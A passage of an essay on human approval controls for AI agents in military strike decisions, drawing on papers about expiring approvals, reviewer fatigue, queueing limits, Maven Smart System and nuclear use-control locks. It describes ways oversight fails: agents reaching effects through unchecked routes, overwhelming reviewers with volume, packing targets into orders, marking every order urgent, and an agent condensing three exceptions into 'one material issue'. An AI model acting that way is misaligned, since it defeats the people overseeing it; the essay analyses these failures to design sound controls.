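| 06:19 | Decision | A patrol reports that the object is a launcher. She approves the order |
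| 06:21 | New information | The drone shows the launcher parked 400 meters away, beside an apartment building |
| 06:22 | Fresh check | A captain presses "send". The program compares the order with the current target record and finds a different location |
| 06:22 | Lapse | The program blocks the order and cancels the approval. A strike at the new location needs a new order and a new decision |
| 06:22 | Record | The program logs the order, the approval, the new location and the reason for blocking it |

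If the launcher had stayed where it was, the program would have sent the order once and marked the approval as used. If the colonel hadn't answered by 06:30, the order would have lapsed without any decision.

Classification works only if the agent can't categorize its own actions. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an engineer maintains the list of actions and marks which ones are reversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

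The colonel also needs to see the same order that the program will check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ensure this in *Beyond Approved Actions* by using the same content for the display and the later check. Showing her a summary written by the agent is riskier. If her screen showed only "launcher, warehouse district", she wouldn't know about a second aim point in the order. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance case in which software finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, the agent condenses them into "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary. They address this by storing the agent's summary as a claim, next to the facts it describes, so that anyone can compare the two.

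The same insurance case shows that the person who clicks the approval button must have the authority to approve that particular action. The junior underwriter has access to the button, but the property's insured value of $8.2 million requires a senior underwriter. Likewise, the release program has to check both who the colonel is and whether she may approve this kind of strike against this kind of target.

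Many products let the reviewer only allow or deny an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit it. This would help if the colonel accepted everything in the order except the time of attack. But the edited order is a new action, so the program has to classify and check it again.

These checks take very little time. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, tested his company's prototype of such a program on an ordinary developer's computer. Half of its decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent took less than 10. When he simulated a timeout or used the off switch, the prototype denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the person who must approve the action, and every held order lengthens that person's queue.

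Fatmi's prototype links each entry in the record to the one before it with a code computed from the entry's contents, so later alterations are visible. Investigators can use the record to establish whether the colonel approved the location that the aircraft hit, though the record can't stop a bad strike.

### Why approvals should expire

The colonel's decision at 06:19 was reasonable, but it no longer applied by 06:22. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of an insurance payment. An agent that is allowed to approve payments below $5,000 by itself approves one for $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The agent's approval was valid when it was given, but it doesn't cover the revised claim.

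They therefore separate an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is permission to act now. The approval stays in the record permanently. The allowance ends as soon as a fact that the decision relied on changes, and it doesn't come back if the fact changes back. If the launcher drove around the block and returned to the warehouse, the colonel's earlier approval would no longer permit action, because a different vehicle could have parked there or civilians could have gathered around it.

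Authority can change even when the facts about the target don't. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. A trading agent gets permission for an order in epoch 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it because it carries the old number. In the headquarters, a higher command might at 06:20 forbid strikes in the warehouse district. The target record would look the same, but the colonel would no longer have the authority she used at 06:19.

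Approving "the strike" would also be too broad. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to a particular target, the intended result, a version of the plan, an expiry time and a single use. The software marks the approval as used just before it acts, and the approval stays used even if the computer then crashes. If the connection fails and the captain gets no acknowledgment of an order, the squadron may or may not have received it. A program that automatically tried again could cause two strikes. With a single-use approval, someone has to find out what happened before trying again.

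An exact order can still have effects that nobody approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has permission to mark an invoice as paid, but a database rule automatically adds a notification. Their software holds the changes in a temporary state, compares them with what the user approved, and makes them permanent only if the two match. On 206 public business tasks, it let through every correct change and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers tested. This works for databases because software can undo a change before it becomes permanent. The headquarters could use it to catch a message to an ally that the strike order automatically triggers, but not to check the effects of an explosion, which can't be undone.

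Bhadane and colleagues used 42 scripted cases to compare their design with one that never rechecks an approval. Of the 23 actions that shouldn't have gone ahead given the final facts, 15 took effect without rechecking and one took effect with it. (In that one case, the facts changed after the software had released the action.) Rechecking also raised the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, and the design they compared against was built without rechecking. The results therefore show that the mechanism works as specified, but they don't measure how often approvals go out of date in real use.

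The hardest design decision is which changes should cancel an approval. If every change does, the colonel will have to approve the same strike repeatedly over events as minor as a late truck. In a separate test, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases. Software that reacted to any change made 74 new checks and needlessly canceled all five approvals, while software that monitored only the listed facts canceled none. But a list can omit something important. If it includes the launcher's location but not the presence of civilians nearby, a school bus could stop beside the launcher without affecting the approval. Bhadane and colleagues recommend a wider list or another review when it's unclear what a decision depends on. The extra interruptions are probably worth it for a strike.

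Shajari argues that the software has to check again at the last point before the effect, because an early check can't make a delayed action safe. The release program checks the strike order when the captain sends it, but the aircraft may need another 20 minutes to reach the target. If the launcher moves during the flight, the program can stop the strike only if the crew can still receive a cancellation. The last check on a strike therefore belongs in the cockpit, just before the crew release the weapon.

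### Defaults, second persons and coded locks

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for controlling access to computers, and two of them describe most of what the release program does.

"Fail-safe defaults" means that the system denies access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and justify it on the grounds that mistakes then tend to block access, which people notice. Someone mistakenly left off a list of permitted users can't get in and soon complains, whereas someone mistakenly left off a list of forbidden users gets in, and nobody may notice. Being refused access to a file is usually harmless, but a military unit that can't get permission to defend itself could be harmed by the refusal.

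"Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the person's authority might have changed in the meantime. The \$4,800 payment is a modern case of this problem. Even when every access is checked, the check only establishes whether somebody gave permission, not whether the decision was wise.

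Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript", which is similar to an authorization break, as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule gives people a chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that need two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. One of their examples was the firing of nuclear weapons.

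The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, describes the two-person rule for access to nuclear weapons. At least two people must be present, both cleared and knowledgeable about the task, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized action by the other, so a second person who watches without understanding the work doesn't satisfy the rule. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars people with access to sensitive information about how the weapons are vulnerable to unauthorized detonation from serving on a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. By analogy, the engineers who maintain the release program shouldn't also approve strikes.

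The two-person rule protects against one person acting alone, but it offers less protection if both people collude or believe the same faulty display. It covers the handling of weapons but not the decision to use them, which the president alone has the authority to make.

A permissive action link is a lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon system. It prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without entering a prescribed code. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has researched their history, traces the first order to deploy these locks to June 1962. The original concern was American weapons based in allied countries, more than terrorists or rogue American troops. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the locks for weapons in NATO countries among the most urgent national projects.

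The lock lets soldiers have a weapon without being able to use it, and keeping credentials from an agent serves the same purpose. The nuclear handbook also describes a safety device inside modern warheads that responds only to a particular signal of human intent. That signal can't be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. Similarly, a headquarters shouldn't keep the colonel's approval key in any file that the agents can read.

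A code only works if people keep it secret. According to a well-known story, the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story confuses permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. If the story is otherwise right, the missiles' lock enforced almost nothing, because anyone who had heard the code could enter it.

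Even a good lock confirms only that someone entered the right code. The order behind the code could still be unlawful or based on a false alarm. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction describes controls on use as a way to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and it defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. The department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) treats such control as a combination of design features, operating procedures, security and safety rules. Software that enforces approvals likewise needs people who control the keys, maintain the lists and investigate failures.

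### Lost connections and emergency overrides

The nuclear field's "always/never" rule requires that a weapon always work when the president authorizes its use and never detonate otherwise. These aims conflict because each additional lock makes unauthorized use less likely but can also fail when the order is genuine.

Submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch a ballistic missile, so a broken communications link has the same effect as a refusal. A 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article described the links from the president to these submarines as few, fragile and one-way. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes an instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, that includes a figure for the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out. A headquarters could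 calculate the same figure for its own approvals. For example, if the colonel who approves orders is out of contact one time in ten, one genuine order in ten will lapse.

The obvious remedies are a second communications link and a deputy with the same authority. Wei and Shu would also plan for a reduced mode of operation, because they think a system that stops whenever a component is missing may be safe but is brittle. Planners also have to decide what stopping means, since an aircraft can't stand still while it waits for an answer. It might circle outside the defended area until it reaches a set fuel level and then fly home.

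The release program can also lose contact with the target. If the drone's video fails at 06:20, the target record will still show the old location, and a naive check would detect no change. Zhang and colleagues handle a similar problem in databases with a third result, "indeterminate", which applies when the software can't establish everything that happened. This result stops automatic work, just as a mismatch does. The release program could likewise require a sighting from the last few minutes and block the order if there isn't one.

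Most organizations also want an override for emergencies. The 2024 nuclear instruction allows no deviation from established procedures "except in an emergency". Its definition covers unexpected circumstances that may demand immediate action, when an accident, a natural event, a hostile act or combat has made people or equipment unavailable. The exception for combat is narrow for weapons that spend almost all their time in storage or on alert, but it could apply every day at a headquarters at war. The headquarters' override therefore needs a tighter definition, such as the loss of both communications links during an attack on friendly forces.

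Bhadane and colleagues allow "break-glass" access, an emergency override, and require a log of each use. It would make sense to limit the override to named people, so that no agent can use it, and to have it expire after one action. Somebody should also read the log, because if staff override the pause every night, it is probably too slow or in the wrong place. This fits another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine.

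### Other routes to the same effect

The release program controls only the actions that pass through it. Bhadane and colleagues concede that their software can't stop a payment made through a system it doesn't cover, or a direct change to a database. In the headquarters, the strike order might also reach the squadron by radio, chat message or an older planning program. Another agent might have permission to change the squadron's flight schedule, which would have much the same effect. A headquarters would have to list all these routes, which gets harder as more offices deploy their own agents.

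Before starting a protected task, Zhang and colleagues' software checks every route by which the task could cause lasting changes. If it finds one that it can neither observe nor block, it doesn't start the task. This is practical for a small database, but in a headquarters with hundreds of connected systems, probably no protected task could start.

Putting the check at the receiving end may be easier. In Fatmi's prototype, the tool that carries out an action runs it only with a permit for that exact action, so the route the request took doesn't matter. A permissive action link has the same advantage because the lock is in or on the weapon itself. The squadron could similarly refuse any strike order without a valid permit from the release program, whether the order came from an agent, a chat message or a familiar voice on the radio.

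Fatmi calls his barrier "non-bypassable", and none of the bypass attempts he lists succeeded. But by his own measure of coverage, about 7 in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced deliberately. That may be right, but a real headquarters will have faults and malformed requests too. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to show a system prevents all unauthorized use, one must show that its designers anticipated every possible threat, so the matter is hard to settle.

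### When doing nothing is dangerous

Fail-safe defaults are based on the assumption that refusal is safe. This is true of most strikes, because the target will usually still be there after another look. It isn't true when a missile is heading for a ship, which is why Talbert exempts missile defense from his proposals. It may not be true of the suspected launcher either. If the order lapses at 06:30 and the launcher fires at 06:35, people could die because of the delay.

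The quantities used earlier to decide whether review is worthwhile also help here. Suppose that nobody answers before the deadline. On average, acting without approval is better than doing nothing only if

(1 − p)·B > p·H

where p is again the chance of error, H the harm of a wrong action and B the benefit of a correct one, which now includes any harm it prevents. With the earlier illustrative numbers, inaction came out slightly better, and B would have to rise from 20 to about 20.4 to change that. If a correct strike would save a crowded base and B were 200, acting would bring an average gain of 176.

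The calculation shows that inaction is a choice, and that someone should decide in advance when it is the right one. It doesn't show that the agent should strike when the colonel is silent, because the result depends on p, which the agent may badly underestimate. An opponent who knew about such a rule could also try to provoke a strike by jamming the colonel's communications. And a force may be unable to use the rule if the law requires a person to decide.

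A commander could also preauthorize a smaller action than the strike, to be taken if nobody answers by the deadline. At 06:30, the release program would cancel the strike order, warn every unit within the launcher's range to take cover, and keep the drone overhead. It might also jam the launcher's communications, if the commander had accepted the risk of disrupting civilian signals nearby. These steps would help protect people, and the strike would still need the colonel's approval.

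## How many approvals people can give

So far the colonel has had only one order to consider, but agents that turn an intelligence report into three options within a minute could easily send her more. Suppose forty strike orders arrive together at 06:12 and all lapse at 06:30. If she spends 45 seconds on each, she decides 24 and the other 16 lapse, and if she spends five minutes on each, she decides only three.

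### Why queues get long

The arrival rate is the number of proposals that reach the reviewers in an hour, and the review time is how long a reviewer spends on one proposal, on average. Together with the number of reviewers, they determine utilization, the share of the reviewers' working time that the proposals take up:

utilization = arrivals per hour × review time in hours ÷ number of reviewers

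A reviewer who can handle 80 proposals an hour spends 45 seconds on each. If agents send her 40 an hour, she is busy half the time, a utilization of 0.5. If they send 100, her utilization is 1.25, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour for as long as they keep up that pace.

At exactly 80 arrivals an hour, utilization is 1, and over time the queue grows without limit. She would keep up if a proposal arrived every 45 seconds and each took exactly that long to review. But in some minutes no proposals arrive and in others five do, and one proposal may take ten seconds and the next four minutes. She can't use a quiet minute to review proposals that haven't arrived yet, and she has no spare capacity to clear the extra work that builds up in a busy one.

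The same unevenness makes waits long well before that point. The standard formula for a queue with a single server, here one reviewer, gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1 ÷ (μ − λ), where μ is the number of proposals she can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The formula assumes that proposals arrive at random, that review times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution), and that she takes proposals in order of arrival. With μ at 80, the results are:

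| Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 1 |
| 60 | 75% | 3 minutes | 3 |
| 72 | 90% | 7.5 minutes | 9 |
| 76 | 95% | 15 minutes | 19 |
| 79 | 99% | 1 hour | 79 |

When proposals rise from 72 to 79 an hour, an increase of about 10 percent, the average time becomes eight times as long. Some orders would also take much longer than the average. At 72 proposals an hour, about one order in eleven would take longer than the 18 minutes that the launcher's order had.

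A headquarters wouldn't match these assumptions exactly. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the average wait at 79 arrivals would fall from an hour to about 30 minutes. But a drone that flies over a depot might set off twenty proposals at once, and such bursts make waits longer. Near full utilization, the queue takes days to reach its long-run average, so a surge of an hour or two causes shorter waits than the last row suggests.

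### Maven Smart System's figures

The best-known figures on military approvals come from Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the software puts a yellow box around each potential target that its vision models find in drone or satellite video. A user can then select the target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike, all in one program. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, says people once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

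A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 30 targets an hour without the software and 80 with it, or one every two minutes compared with one every 45 seconds. A faster approval isn't necessarily a more careless one, because the software may have removed the time spent searching without reducing the time spent thinking.

In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told her the US military as a whole could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision raised this to 1,000 and language models to 5,000. Actual volumes have usually been below these capacities. In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find potential targets for Ukraine. It sent Ukraine 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to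 Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

Strikes came much faster in the 2026 Iran war. CSIS reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The most ambitious figure is a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hoped units could reach it with the system, which the 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises. The total includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it doesn't mean 1,000 strikes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal as 1,000 "tactical decisions".

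The utilization formula gives the smallest number of reviewers who could keep up with each volume. The review times of five minutes and one hour are illustrative.

| Volume | Per hour | Reviewers at 45 seconds each | At 5 minutes each | At 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record day for Ukraine, 267 targets | 11 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Average day in Iran, 342 targets | 14 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| First day in Iran, 1,000 targets | 42 | 1 | 4 | 42 |
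| Reported capacity, 5,000 targets a day | 208 | 3 | 18 | 209 |
| Army goal, 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 13 | 84 | More than 1,000 |

The table assumes that work arrives evenly around the clock. For the wars, it counts only targets that the military struck or forwarded, not those that reviewers rejected. Real approvals are also spread across several staffs, so no single group of 13 or 84 people would decide everything.

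Even with an hour for each target, just 15 reviewers on duty could have covered an average day of the Iran war. There is no public account of how many people reviewed these targets or for how long, but volume alone would not have prevented a careful review. At the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, however, the headquarters would need anywhere from a dozen reviewers to more than a thousand, depending on how long each review takes.

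### How long a review should take

The formula can be used with any review time, including one that is far too short. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. GZERO Media (2026) adds that he could see little of the software's reasons for flagging them. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

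The 45-second figure is therefore an officer's estimate of how fast he can sign off, and it doesn't measure how many errors he catches. Earlier reviewers may have done some of the checking before a target reached him. If so, 45 seconds could be enough for his part, but the calculation should include those reviewers too.

An older experiment suggests how much human work remains after software speeds up planning. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a test from the early 2000s of CADET, a program that filled in the details of an Army plan. A team of four or five officers took three to four hours to make each plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET took less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and correcting the result. Nine serving officers gave the two sets of plans about the same grades.

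CADET saved a great deal of time, but review took about 20 of the remaining 22 minutes, so faster software could have saved at most two more. One copy of CADET could have produced 30 plans an hour, enough to keep ten reviewers busy. The program is long out of date, but any planning software that gets faster without making its results easier to check will have the same problem.

Evidence from outside the military also suggests that reviewers with less time let more through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

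The time allowed for a review should depend on what the reviewer has to check. Woodcock and Dorsey note that the law of war requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and they describe friction as the space to do this. They also worry that fast operations could gradually change what counts as feasible. If 45-second reviews became normal, a commander might start to see a five-minute check as an unreasonable burden.

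### The other 920 proposals

If agents reach the Army's goal and produce 1,000 proposals an hour, a headquarters with one reviewer who handles 80 an hour will leave 920 unreviewed. The system's default determines what happens to those.

| Default | Reviewed each hour | The other 920 | After eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold by default | 80 | Wait or lapse | 7,360 proposals still pending or lapsed |
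| Veto window | 80 | Go ahead unreviewed | 7,360 actions carried out unreviewed |

If 2 percent of the proposals are wrong, as in the earlier examples, the veto window lets through about 18 wrong actions an hour that nobody has looked at. The hold stops those 18, but it also stops about 900 good ones.

An agent can't get around a hold by proposing actions faster, because each action needs its own approval and pending orders have no effect until they are approved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI would turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. (CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes him at the start of a report on decision-support systems.) With a hold, people can still make the final decisions however fast the AI works. AI can cut the preparation to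 seconds, but the whole process will take longer unless people also decide very quickly.

A fast flow of proposals can defeat a hold indirectly, through how people respond to the backlog. If no new proposals came in, the reviewer would need 92 hours to clear the 7,360 that piled up in eight. If the headquarters told her to decide all 1,000 every hour, she would have 3.6 seconds for each. The headquarters could also preauthorize more kinds of action, or replace the hold with a veto window "until the backlog clears". These changes may all look reasonable to people who are losing a battle, and none of them requires anyone to break into the release program. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

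A backlog also changes which proposals get attention. If the reviewer takes proposals in the order they arrive and each lapses after 18 minutes, she will soon see only proposals that are nearly 18 minutes old and based on outdated information. Taking the newest first would avoid this, but an important proposal could then lapse before she reaches it. The queue therefore needs to be sorted by importance. If software does the sorting, it effectively chooses which 80 of the 1,000 proposals a person sees, which is Talbert's triage trap again. A second officer could check the sorting, but would then be unavailable to review proposals.

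### Tired reviewers

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is as careful with the five-hundredth proposal as with the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's care as requests pile up.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labeled each one himself. He considered 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 so dangerous that software should block them. A program then gave every action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others went ahead.

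To test how much the labels depended on the reviewer, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The kappa figure suggests that the labels are debatable, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree, because one model playing three roles is a poor substitute for three people.

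The simulated reviewer's reliability follows this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has examined, C is the number they can examine before they start to tire, and r is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance falls to 60 percent by the 45th action and to 20 percent by the 65th, where it stays.

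Turan then varied the threshold, and so the share of actions that went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer let through more of the dangerous ones than sending about two-thirds did. The extra reviews tired the reviewer, who then let through dangerous actions later in the queue.

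No people reviewed the actions in this simulation. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and testing that assumption would take a study with real people. The formula also leaves out recovery, even after a night's sleep, and assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The safest share of actions to review would probably be different in a headquarters. Two-thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, so it isn't surprising that reviewing about two-thirds worked best. If most of the agents' proposals were routine truck movements, the best share could be much lower.

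The simulation also differs from an authorization break in that the reviewer can't stop after 25 actions and leave the rest until tomorrow. Every action either goes ahead by itself or gets an answer from the reviewer, however tired. Under a hold, the reviewer could stop and the other hundred actions would stay pending. In Turan's model, with a capacity of 25, this would let through no dangerous actions. That is too optimistic, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, but it shows that the extra danger comes from making a tired person answer everything, not from holding every action.

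### Adding reviewers

Adding reviewers is the most obvious remedy for overload, but how they share the work matters almost as much as how many there are. Suppose 13 reviewers handle 1,000 proposals an hour at 45 seconds each. If each has a separate queue and an equal share of the proposals, the average time to a decision is 19.5 minutes. If all 13 draw from one shared queue, the standard formula for several servers gives about two minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. But a shared queue works only if every reviewer has the knowledge and authority to decide every proposal, and a logistics officer who is free can't take over a strike order from a colonel.

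Adding people also helps only at the slowest step. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a university report from 2024, explains that decisions to use force often pass through several layers of people and machines. In Probasco's account, Maven Smart System carries a strike request from the analysts through the chain of command to the unit that fires. If the analysts can check 200 targets an hour, the lawyers 30 and the colonel 80, no more than 30 fully checked orders can come out in an hour, even with a second colonel.

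Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but make decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each at 1,000 decisions an hour. Giving each decision five minutes would take 84 reviewers at a time, or 252 people in three shifts. That is far more than 20, but only about an eighth of the 2003 cell. An army that could find 2,000 people to do targeting by hand could presumably find 252 reviewers, though training them and giving them the authority to approve strikes would be harder.

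The larger problem is growth in the reviewing load. Naito studies institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI makes it easy to submit more work for people to review. Proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the time each one needs and C is now the total reviewing time available. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Hiring the same number of people each year increases capacity linearly, but the load compounds and still eventually exceeds it.

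Naito's argument is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. Growth in military systems could be faster than those rates. According to CSIS, Palantir says the number of Maven Smart System users doubled every six months for more than two years. More users don't necessarily mean more proposals, but if proposals grew at the same rate, doubling the number of reviewers would let them keep up for another six months.

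### Fewer proposals, or larger ones

Slowing the growth of the load works better than a single increase in capacity, so Naito favors limits on intake. A headquarters can set these more easily than a patent office can, because anyone may file a patent application, while the headquarters decides how many agents it runs and how often they may submit orders. It could, for example, allow three options for each decision and have the release program reject near-duplicates.

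A limit on the number of proposals can backfire if it ignores their size. An agent that may submit only ten orders an hour could put ten targets in each. Naito contrasts a patent application with three claims on ten pages with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Naito would estimate the reviewers' workload from features that software can count, because judging the content would either depend on unreliable AI or take up their time. For a strike order, the count might include the aim points, the intelligence sources and the civilian buildings nearby. These counts need testing against actual review times, and Naito's own score has not been tested this way.

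Grouping related proposals can save a lot of time, but only where they share evidence. Suppose agents propose strikes on six buildings at one military base. Each review takes six minutes, five of which are spent on the same intelligence about the base. Reviewing the proposals separately takes 36 minutes, while reviewing them together takes 11. Grouping also lets the colonel see the strikes' combined effect. But if the intelligence is wrong, she could approve six strikes because of one mistake. She also needs to be able to remove a single building from the group, or she may approve a doubtful target to avoid delaying the other five strikes.

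If six unrelated strikes shared a screen, the headquarters would record one approval instead of six, but a genuine review would still take 36 minutes.

### Checking a sample

In sampling, a person reviews a random selection of proposals and the rest go ahead. If 20 proposals in 1,000 are wrong and a reviewer examines 50, she will see one wrong proposal on average, and the other 19 will go through. The 950 unreviewed actions have no authorization break, so sampling suits preauthorized classes of action, such as routine supply runs. It shows how often the agents are wrong, which helps the headquarters decide which actions need a full review.

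A stricter version holds the whole batch until the sample passes. If the reviewer finds one wrong proposal, all 1,000 stop. But even a reviewer who recognizes every wrong proposal she sees has about a 36 percent chance of passing the batch, because a sample of 50 may contain none of the 20 wrong ones. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a sample of about 140, which would take one reviewer an hour and three-quarters at 45 seconds per proposal.

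Checking a sample can work for actions that resemble one another, such as hundreds of fuel deliveries planned by the same software. It is a bad fit for strikes, because a good sample shows that most of the targets are probably correct but doesn't protect the people in a building targeted by mistake.

### A ceiling that slows the agents down

A load ceiling limits how much one reviewer may have to review in a given time. When the reviewer reaches it, the release program stops accepting proposals for that person until they have rested or a colleague takes over. The agents then have to slow down to match the people reviewing their work, whereas most of the pressure in a headquarters is on people to keep up with the machine.

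What happens when requests exceed the ceiling matters most. Turan responds to overload by sending fewer actions for review and letting more of them run, which may be sensible for a coding agent that installs packages. But the headquarters has to keep holding consequential actions until someone approves them. If it approved the overflow automatically, people would not even have the chance to object that a veto window gives them.

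The earlier test of whether review is worthwhile offers one way to limit how many proposals a person reviews. With its illustrative figures, review stops being worthwhile when the reviewer catches fewer than about 15 percent of wrong proposals. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches half of them and then tires according to Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25. Her detection rate falls below 15 percent at the 61st proposal. Beyond that point, reviewing does more harm than letting the agents act unreviewed. Since acting unreviewed also brought a small average loss, the best choice is to pause until a fresh reviewer is available.

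The figure of 61 is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and a commander shouldn't adopt it. To set a real limit, the headquarters would have to measure how its own reviewers' performance changes over a shift, using the kinds of proposals they normally see. It would probably want to set the limit well below the break-even point, because a reviewer who catches only 16 percent of errors provides little protection.

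A second limit could apply to the queue. If the release program allows each reviewer only five pending orders, and the colonel decides one every five minutes, each order should get a decision within about 25 minutes. The program would refuse a sixth order immediately rather than let it wait and lapse. The agent could then keep watching the target or withdraw a less important order to make room. Since that again lets software choose what the colonel sees, she should have a list of the withdrawn and refused orders.

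Ceilings also need room for emergencies. The 84 reviewers in the calculation would be busy 99 percent of the time, so a large burst of proposals would leave them behind for hours. Reducing that to 80 percent would take 105 reviewers. A smaller headquarters could reserve part of each reviewer's hour for urgent orders. An officer, rather than an agent, would decide which orders are urgent, because an agent under a quota might mark them all urgent.

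Someone will want to raise the ceiling on approvals in the middle of a battle. As with the emergency override, only named people should be able to raise it, and each increase should expire. The release program can also record how long agents wait for reviewers. If they wait forty minutes of every hour, the commander can see how much time is lost to the shortage of reviewers and decide whether to add people or accept the slower pace.

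## Whether a pause improves the decision

A ceiling on approvals might give the colonel five minutes for each order instead of 45 seconds, but she won't necessarily catch more mistakes. If she trusts the map and its label, she could study them for five minutes and reach the same answer. The earlier test of whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches, and experiments now give some idea of that share and what raises it.

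A break can give the colonel time, make her think, or bring her information. She gets time if the approval button stays gray for a minute. She has to think if the software makes her state what she believes the object is before she can approve. She gets information if a patrol reports from the warehouse. Supporters of pauses often treat the three as one, but researchers have mostly tested them separately and found different results.

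### A five-second minimum

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the US policy group, calls for a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose screen shows a hostile boat with a confidence score of 94 percent. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what might be wrong with it, and she authorizes the strike.

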